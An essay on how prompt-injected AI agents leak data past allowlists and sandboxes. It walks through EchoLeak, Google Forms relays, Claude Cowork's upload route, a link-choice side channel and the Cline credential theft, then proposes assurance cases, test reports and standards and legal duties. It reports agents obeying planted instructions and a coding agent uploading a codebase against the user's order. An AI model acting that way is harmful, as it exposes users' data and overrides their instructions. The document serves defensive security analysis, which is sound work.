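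The newer wording describes the whole product better. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which apps stay on. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and personal users can turn it off for a single chat.

### Approved destinations that store or relay data

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, bypassed a rule that let the browser load images only from approved domains, many of them Microsoft's own. Microsoft set this rule because an image's address can carry private data out.

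One of those domains belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser contacted only Microsoft, as the rule required, and Microsoft's service then passed the data to the attacker's server. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that researchers at Aim Security had first found a similar relay in SharePoint. It worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, so they kept searching the approved domains until they found one that required no action from the victim.

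The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files and Teams messages. According to Ravia, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented it. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Superhuman's mail assistant had a similar rule. Its list of approved domains included Google Docs' domain, which also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can collect and store responses. An attacker could therefore make the assistant submit the user's mail to the attacker's own form. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the security firm PromptArmor reports getting the full text of several sensitive emails, and parts of more than 40, from a single answer. It told Superhuman on a Friday evening in December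 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and deployed a first patch on Tuesday, but work on further findings continued until 11 January.

PromptArmor published that account in January 2026. In April, it found that OpenAI's Codex could leak mail through the same Google service, exposing legal correspondence and financial plans. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, according to PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*. A publicly documented gap that one vendor has closed may thus remain open at another. EchoLeak wasn't new either; Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products".

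Claude Cowork had a stricter rule. Anthropic ran the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and blocked traffic to nearly every outside address. It had to allow traffic to its own servers because Cowork needs them to function, but those servers also store files for anyone with an Anthropic account. A planted document could give Claude the key to an attacker's account and get it to upload the user's files there. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the stolen file contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers. The firm mainly demonstrated the attack on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, then got Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route.

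Anthropic describes the failure in *How we contain Claude across products*: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of its list as a set of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function the destination offers. It fixed the flaw with a program inside the virtual machine that inspects traffic to Anthropic's servers and rejects any request without the key issued for that session. The program also blocks requests that would have the server fetch something from elsewhere, which could otherwise allow a relay like the one in EchoLeak.

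### Routes that the rules didn't cover

Superhuman's list of approved domains applied to images, but the assistant could open any address when it searched the web. An attacker didn't need Google's forms service, because the assistant could send the emails directly to the attacker's server.

Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a company's mail, files and messages, asks for the user's permission before sending an email or posting a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, reports that the agent did not ask before sending messages addressed to the user.

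Opening a message sent to the user could leak data to an attacker, because the message could contain images from outside websites. A developer could easily consider such messages harmless, since users can't steal from themselves. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the leaked data was a set of download links that gave anyone who had them access to the user's files. The attack worked in all five trials. When PromptArmor switched from automatic model selection to Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable model searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

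PromptArmor treated this as a risk in the product's design rather than a specific bug. It mentioned no fix from Microsoft, but said administrators could block downloads of sensitive files as a workaround. Employees then can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel.

The rule for Claude's web-fetch tool was better designed. Willison (2026) explains that the tool could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. A planted instruction to open an address with private data added to it would therefore fail. However, Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker's page could offer many links, and the attacker could learn something from which one Claude chose.

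A choice among m links can convey up to log₂ m bits. With 32 links this is 5 bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet, so 30 choices could spell out a name and a town. Stealing a one-megabyte mailbox would take about 1.6 million choices. The rule had not stopped the leak, but it had greatly limited how much data each choice could carry. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations.

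Willison reports that Anthropic closed the gap by removing the tool's ability to follow such links. The company paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the flaw itself. The fix also limits legitimate research, since Claude can no longer use the tool to click through from one page to the next.

### Demonstrations and thefts

Researchers carried out all these attacks to show they were possible. Microsoft says no bad actors accessed sensitive user data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. The accounts of the other flaws don't describe any thefts by criminals.

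Anthropic observes that when an injection steers an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. A victim whose files went to an approved domain might never find out about the leak.

A real attacker exploited a similar weakness at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline had set up Claude Code to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. The sorting job had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. But it shared a store of temporary files with the job that did, so an attacker could use an injected instruction to tamper with those files and reach the credentials. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem, but Willison writes that Cline failed to deal with the report promptly. An anonymous attacker then published an altered version of the product. It only installed another agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines, but the same access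 would have allowed much worse.

### A wrong rule and a fooled classifier

In EchoLeak, a classifier and a rule failed in the same attack, so the two can be compared. Microsoft's classifier missed the email because its instructions seemed to be meant for the recipient. Ravia says this makes such an email inherently difficult to detect, and that good collections of real injections for training classifiers are scarce. He has a commercial interest, since Aim sells its own protection against these attacks. Retraining the classifier on this email wouldn't show which other wordings it would miss.

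The mistake in the rule is much easier to state. Let host(r) be the domain that receives a request r, L the list of approved domains, and readers(r) everyone who could end up with the data in the request. Let A be the people the user has approved. The browser checked that:

host(r) ∈ L

To prevent data theft, the developers needed something stronger:

readers(r) ⊆ A

The first condition protects the data only if every request that meets it also meets the second. A single relay or public form on an approved domain breaks this rule, but finding one usually shows how to fix the gap. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic added the condition that the request must carry the session's own key, so that uploads can't go to a stranger's account. An engineer can read the program and confirm that it rejects every other key, whatever a planted document tells Claude to do. Reading a retrained classifier can't confirm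 that it rejects every malicious email.

Rules that block outgoing data help most when the model fails badly, because they don't depend on the model refusing. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the colleague's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had supplied the instructions, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach.

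PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes an agent guarded by another LLM rather than a fixed rule. The agent emailed customer records to an attacker, and the guardrail failed to stop it. A fixed list of allowed recipients would have blocked that email unless the attacker's address was on it.

A gap that is easy to close can still stay open for a long time. A precise rule lets a vendor check its work, but someone still has to do it. PromptArmor writes that Johann Rehberger found the flaw in Claude's ordinary chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but didn't fix it. Anthropic then launched Cowork with the same gap.

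### Can anyone list every way out?

An engineer can prove that one check never lets data through to an untrusted recipient, but the proof is of little use if data can leave another way. Claiming to have found every way data can leave a large product seems uncomfortably similar to claiming to have trained a classifier on every attack.

Even if an administrator sets Claude Cowork's network controls to block all traffic, data can still leave through web search and web fetch, which bypass those controls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that this is documented but easy to miss. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* tries to list that product's channels, and its entries for email and Teams messages include both ways for an attacker's text to enter and ways for data to leave.

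Data can leave even through an agent's connection to its vendor. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, researchers found that Grok's coding agent uploaded a user's entire codebase to xAI's servers, although the user had told it never to upload a file. No attacker was involved, but a firewall that allows the agent to contact its vendor wouldn't have prevented the upload.

Lists also go out of date. Anthropic at first ran all of Cowork inside the virtual machine, but it later moved the agent's main program outside, along with add-on tools installed on the user's computer. It says moving the main program had little effect on security because the agent's code still runs inside. Still, after every such change, someone has to review again how data can leave. Anthropic also warns that the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does after a customer has approved it.

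Combinations of features are even harder to assess. In Copilot Cowork, a message to oneself, an image in a message and a download link for one's own file are each harmless, but together they leaked the user's files. The update that made Codex vulnerable to the Google Forms attack added more than 90 plugins and features. Ninety features form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 groups of three. Most of those combinations are surely irrelevant, but somebody has to decide which ones matter.

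The comparison with classifiers goes too far, though, because a vendor doesn't control what attackers write but does build, or choose to allow, the routes by which data can leave. It can send all traffic through one checkpoint, block everything by default and allow only a few narrow functions. Anthropic's experience is encouraging because the widely used isolation software in its products proved dependable, and the part that failed was the small filter it had written itself. A vendor can also remove routes, as OpenAI does in Lockdown Mode, although OpenAI doesn't claim to have found them all.

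OpenAI comes close to the stronger condition when it advises administrators to let an app make changes only if they are confident that only people they trust can see the result. This is a better test than whether the app is trustworthy, because attackers could use trustworthy services run by Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. But an administrator has to apply this test to every action of every app, usually without seeing how the app works.

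How well a rule can protect data therefore depends on the size of the product. Our mail assistant can send messages and display answers that may include links and images. A developer could examine each of these ways for data to leave, block outside images, turn links into plain text and check every recipient. For an agent with broad access to a company's mail, files, chat and browser, nobody has yet published a complete list of the ways data can leave, so a rule that covers the known ones will reduce the risk of theft by an unknown amount.

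## What evidence would show that a deployment is safe from data theft?

To show that a railway signal or a nuclear reactor is safe, engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its sub-claims, evidence and assumptions. A good one also names the findings that would prove the claim wrong, so critics know what to look for. A customer can write an assurance case for an LLM agent in the same way.

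### An assurance case for the mail assistant

Suppose the law firm decides to use a limited version of our mail assistant after all. The assistant can search the mailbox, read and send mail, and display answers, but it can't browse the web. The mail server rejects messages to anyone the partners haven't approved. The display shows links as plain text and loads no external images. The firm wants to claim that no planted instruction can cause mailbox content to reach a party the user has not approved.

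Let C be the channels through which data can actually leave, and L the channels on the firm's list. For each channel c, let T(c) be the transfers that the code lets through, P(c) those that the firm's policy permits, and G(c) those that take no mailbox content to an unapproved party. The claim is true if:

C ⊆ L, and T(c) ⊆ P(c) ⊆ G(c) for every channel c in L

The claim is that the list is complete, the code lets through only what the policy permits, and the policy permits only what is safe. None of these conditions depends on the model, so the claim can be true even if an attacker fools the model every time. But a single mistake in the list, the code or the policy can make it false.

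| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has listed every outgoing channel | A data-flow map, compared with recorded network traffic | Data leaves by a route that isn't on the map |
| Code outside the model controls each channel | Code review, and a penetration test in which testers write the tool requests themselves | One request gets out without passing a check |
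| The policy is right | Review of concrete cases by people who know the firm's clients | The policy permits a message that the partners would have forbidden |
| The implementation matches the policy | Mathematical proof, or code review with automated tests | The code accepts a message that the policy forbids |
| The firm has measured the remaining risk through approved recipients | An adaptive test, logs and a record of incidents | The risk is higher than the firm agreed to tolerate |
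| Every relevant change triggers a new review | A log of changes, compared with a log of reviews | A change went live and nobody reviewed it |

A data-flow map shows every place where the system stores mailbox content or sends it. For this assistant, outgoing mail and the display are obvious entries, but calendar invitations, automatic forwarding rules and error reports to the vendor are easier to forget. The model is also a channel if it runs on the vendor's servers, because every email it reads goes there. The firm must then either approve the vendor as a recipient or run a model on its own machines.

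Documents alone are poor evidence that a map of the system's outgoing channels is complete, since several large vendors have overlooked such channels in their own products. The firm should also record the system's network traffic for a few weeks and look for destinations that aren't on the map. This won't reveal channels that ordinary use never opens, which is a good reason to hire a penetration tester (someone paid to break in) and to limit the assistant's features.

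The controls are easier to test, because nobody has to trick the model. In the worst case that David C describes, the attacker controls the model's tools. A tester can recreate this by removing the model and writing the tool requests by hand. The mail server should refuse any request to send a message to an unapproved address, whether the address is in the main field, a copy field or a calendar invitation. The result doesn't depend on the wording of an email, so it also covers wordings that nobody has thought of yet.

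The policy is hard to get right. A single list of approved recipients is probably wrong for this firm, because two clients on opposite sides of a merger may both be on it. An email from one client could then make the assistant send that client the other's papers, and the mail server would accept the message. The firm needs a separate list for each client's papers and a way to track whose papers a message draws on, which the labels in FIDES provide. No proof can show that a policy is what the partners want, so they can only check it against cases, including awkward ones such as a shared mailbox or a mailing list whose members change.

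Once the firm has written the policy down precisely, an engineer can prove that a small program enforces it, or at least read the whole program. The proof covers only what the policy states, so it adds nothing if the policy is wrong.

The firm's code can't control what happens after a message arrives. An approved client may forward all mail to an assistant's private account, or a criminal may have taken over the client's mailbox. The firm's claim is therefore, strictly speaking, too strong for its evidence. The firm can guarantee that mailbox content goes only to addresses approved for it, but it can only estimate the risk that the content then reaches anyone else.

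### Where an attack success rate fits

A model's attack success rate can help with that estimate. In the earlier example, the law firm could expect eight thefts a year at a success rate of 0.5%. Suppose the new controls block the outgoing message in six of those eight cases. In the other two, the assistant sends papers to someone who is allowed to read them but didn't ask for them. If one in 20 of those recipients' mailboxes leaks to an outsider, the firm can expect 0.1 thefts a year, or one every ten years.

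At $500,000 a theft, the controls cut the expected loss from $4 million a year to $50,000. To reduce it to $10,000, the firm would need no more than 1 in 1,000 theft attempts to succeed, compared with 1 in 80,000 without the controls. About 3,000 independent attempts with no successes would support the new rate, compared with 240,000 for the old one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how controls outside the model can reduce what the vendor has to prove about the model.

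The success rate can't support the other sub-claims. A model may resist every attack in a test while the mail server fails to check the copy field. A very robust model can even hide this mistake, because it never sends the message that would expose it. Similarly, in the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code, too few attacks fooled the model to show what the classifier added. Testers should therefore evaluate the model and the controls separately, each with the other disabled.

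A successful attack is more informative than a failed one. If an adaptive attacker extracts a client's papers from the full system, the firm learns that at least one sub-claim is false and may be able to tell which one from the logs.

The model's robustness also matters if the assurance case turns out to be wrong. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the list of channels is complete and 99% sure of each of four other sub-claims. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

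0.80 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 77%

Making the other four certain would raise this only to 80%, so further work should go into finding channels. If there is an unlisted channel and attackers know about it, the firm would again have eight thefts a year at a success rate of 0.5%, but fewer than one at 0.05%. A hardened model therefore reduces the harm from mistakes in the design, but it isn't evidence that the design has none.

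### What a test report must state

According to VentureBeat, the industry has no standard for measuring resistance to prompt injection. A customer can still insist on a report with enough information to interpret the result. The table shows what such a report might contain for our mail assistant.

| What the report must state | Example |
|---|---|
| Product version and settings | Version 4.2, extended reasoning on, vendor's classifiers on, recipient check off |
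| Threat model | The attacker can send any email and practise on their own copy, can't see the firm's mailbox, and wants client papers |
| Attempts per scenario | 50 in each of 60 scenarios, with the attack revised after each failure |
| Both success rates | 6 of 3,000 attempts (0.2%) and 2 of 60 scenarios (3.3%) |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the scenario-level rate of 0.4% to 11.5%, if the scenarios are a random sample |
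| Exclusions | Four scenarios dropped because the assistant couldn't finish the task, and no attacks hidden in images |
| Who chose the attacks | The tester, and the vendor saw none of them beforehand |
| Who paid | The vendor, for a fixed fee, with no right to stop publication |
| Access to raw results | Success counts for each scenario are public, and customers' assessors can read the attacks |

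Whether a vendor can report a zero attack success rate can depend on the model's settings. With safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.5% in Anthropic's browser test when it used extended thinking. VentureBeat notes that the rate fell to zero in all 129 environments when Anthropic turned extended thinking off. The 0.5% figure is the relevant one for a customer who wants to use extended thinking. Without safeguards, the lowest rate in the same set of results was 5.9%, for Claude Mythos Preview, which customers couldn't yet buy.

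The 0.2% rate in the example is much more uncertain than it looks, and more attempts in the same 60 scenarios would barely reduce that uncertainty. The range also doesn't account for new kinds of attack or the possibility that the tester chose unrealistic tasks.

Excluding scenarios can change a result considerably. If attackers had broken all four dropped scenarios, the scenario-level rate would have been 6 of 64, or 9.4%. The tester may have had a good reason to drop them, but readers can judge that reason only if it is in the report.

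Vendors reasonably object to publishing every successful attack, since criminals could reuse them. But they can publish the number of successes in each scenario without this risk. A firm whose assistant handles invoices all day would learn more from knowing that five of the six successes came in a scenario about invoices than from either overall rate.

VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a type of agent as untested if the vendor has published no attack success rate for it, and to get written confirmation of which rate applies to their own installation. It also recommends that any request for bids require a test by an adaptive attacker and an attempt by someone outside the vendor to break the product. It says buyers should then run their own test and refuse to launch if the result is above a limit they set in advance.

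This is good advice, and setting the limit in advance stops a firm from deciding afterwards that a bad result is acceptable. But a small firm doesn't have the resources to run the thousands of attempts needed to show that a rate is very low. It will usually learn more from a day testing the mail server's controls, where a correct check refuses a forbidden request every time.

### Who should run the tests?

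A vendor can give a commissioned tester almost anything, including source code, unreleased versions and a copy of the product without its classifiers. With that access, the tester can find out why an attack failed as well as whether it did. But the vendor also pays the tester, sets the question and may decide what to publish, as Anthropic did with the Trajectory Labs test.

The terms of a test contract matter more than who pays for the test, since payment alone doesn't make a result wrong. The tester should choose the attacks, the vendor should agree before the test to publish the result whatever it is, and the report should list any changes the vendor asked for. Otherwise, a vendor could commission five tests and publish only the best result without saying anything false.

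A public bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a successful attack, draws people with many different methods. They can usually test only the finished product, so they may not be able to tell whether the model or a safeguard stopped them. Usually nobody counts the failed attempts, so a bounty can't produce a success rate. However, one valid report can refute a sub-claim.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety. If nobody collects $20,000 for stealing mail from a test account, perhaps nobody could do it, or perhaps people who might have succeeded thought the work was worth more than that. A thief who expects to make $500,000 from news of a merger would keep trying longer. The bounty's rules also matter, because a real attacker can target features that the bounty excludes.

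Government institutes, such as the British and American ones that helped build the Gray Swan benchmark, don't need vendors as paying customers. They can run the same test on several vendors' models and keep dangerous details confidential. But they need a vendor's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or the inner workings of a safeguard. An institute that tests a model before release also can't know which tools the law firm will connect to it a year later.

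Only the firm, or someone it hires, can examine the whole deployment, including its mailboxes, approved addresses and added tools. The firm's tester is unlikely to know as much about the model as the vendor's, but most of the sub-claims aren't about the model. The firm would probably do best to take the model's success rate from the vendor's outside testers and spend its own money on the map, the policy and the controls.

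### What the standards ask for

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a general security standard for AI in December 2025. The standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from ordinary software. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, and on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

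The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Several of its provisions match parts of the assurance case.

| Part of the case | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| List of channels | Keep an inventory of assets, including how they connect | |
| Controls | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems | Verify that the developer built in the controls that the data's custodian specified |
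| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Remaining risk | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour |
| Changes | Review threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting | Repeat the security tests after a major update |

A firm that met all of these provisions would have much of the material for an assurance case, but not yet the case itself. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate or minimum number of attempts. An auditor can more easily confirm that an inventory exists than that it is complete. ETSI requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk whatever controls they have. It lets the operator decide how much of that risk to accept. This is sensible because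 the museum and the law firm can tolerate very different losses, but it means that customers can infer little about the likelihood of theft from a firm's claim to comply with the standard.

Two of the less obvious requirements would help customers a great deal. Developers must tell operators, the organisations that deploy their systems, about any security threat they can't resolve, and operators must tell their users. Prompt injection surely qualifies, given what OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted about it. Both developers and operators must rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, so an operator can't rely on the vendor's system card alone.

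David C of the NCSC links his advice to an earlier version of this standard. He is wary of filters that block known malicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Such a filter therefore adds very little evidence to the assurance case. He recommends choosing vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk. A customer can check this by asking the vendor which sub-claim the product is meant to support.

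The standard is separate from EU law. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as listed by the Estonian standards body EVS, has no associated directive or regulation. A vendor that meets the standard must still check what the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, require of it. Customers may have duties too. ETSI notes that an organisation deploying a system can be a "deployer" under the AI Act, and can also become a "provider" if it changes the system. The law firm should therefore get both legal advice and a security review before it modifies the assistant.

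American guidance for agents is less advanced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a large catalogue of security controls and is writing guides to applying them to AI. Under a project renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, NIST plans one guide for single agents and another for groups of agents. The project has released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which is a different use. For now, an American buyer can apply the general catalogue to the mail server and the network, but has no finished guide from this project for the agent itself.

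### The FTC's reasonable basis rule

In the United States, a vendor's advertising can create a legal duty even where no security standard does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC (1984) says that making such a claim without that basis is unfair and deceptive, and therefore illegal.

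The rule is stricter when an advertisement cites evidence. A company that says "tests prove" something must have at least the support it advertises. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

Suppose the vendor of our mail assistant advertises that none of the 3,000 attacks in its test succeeded. The vendor needs a test that produced that result. The rule also covers implied claims, so if customers would reasonably take the advertisement to mean that their mail can't leak, the vendor needs evidence for that too. The law firm's possible losses are a reason to demand strong evidence. The cost of running hundreds of thousands of attacks is a reason to accept weaker evidence, but a vendor can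 avoid much of that cost by making a narrower claim.

A vendor should also have its product seriously tested before announcing that it is secure. The FTC may consider evidence gathered later when it decides whether to sue, but such evidence doesn't excuse a company that had none when it made the claim. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect a company either.

Evolv Technologies sells security scanners that use AI to look for weapons on people entering schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials afterwards made the scanner more sensitive,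 which led to a false alarm rate of 50%.

 

A classifier for prompt injection trades off missed attacks against false alarms, so a vendor that advertises only how many attacks its classifier catches leaves out how often it flags harmless input.

The complaint also questioned the independence of a test that Evolv had promoted, a report by a sports security centre that it described as validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv failed to disclose that it had helped to design the experiment, had worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and had sponsored lunches at its conferences. A test report that stated who chose the tests, who paid and what the vendor changed would have revealed all of this.

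Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court ruled on them. A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapons detection, false alarms, test results or its use of AI without "competent and reliable evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

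This definition would be hard to apply to prompt injection, because the profession hasn't agreed on a testing method. A vendor could argue that static tests were common practice when it made its claim. The FTC could reply that researchers had already shown how badly static tests predict the success of adaptive attacks. The FTC's argument seems stronger given the research, but the Evolv order binds only Evolv, so it doesn't settle the question for LLM vendors.

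The order also gave customers only limited help. It let some schools cancel their contracts, but Ferguson points out that it didn't make Evolv return any money. He thought even the right to cancel was at the very edge of the FTC's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part of the order. The law firm would do better to put the vendor's security claims into its contract than to rely on the FTC afterwards.

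Regulators are still acting against claims about AI, though on other subjects. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes three cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought in August and September over allegedly false AI claims to investors. Two involved trading platforms or bots that allegedly didn't exist.

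On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The states also cite cybersecurity incidents and want court orders against misleading safety claims (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving its safeguards.

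None of these cases tests a claim about resistance to prompt injection. An FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies could come closer. The agency has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency also wants some of their marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies advertised with what they knew. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC didn't say whether it had found any violations when it confirmed the investigation.
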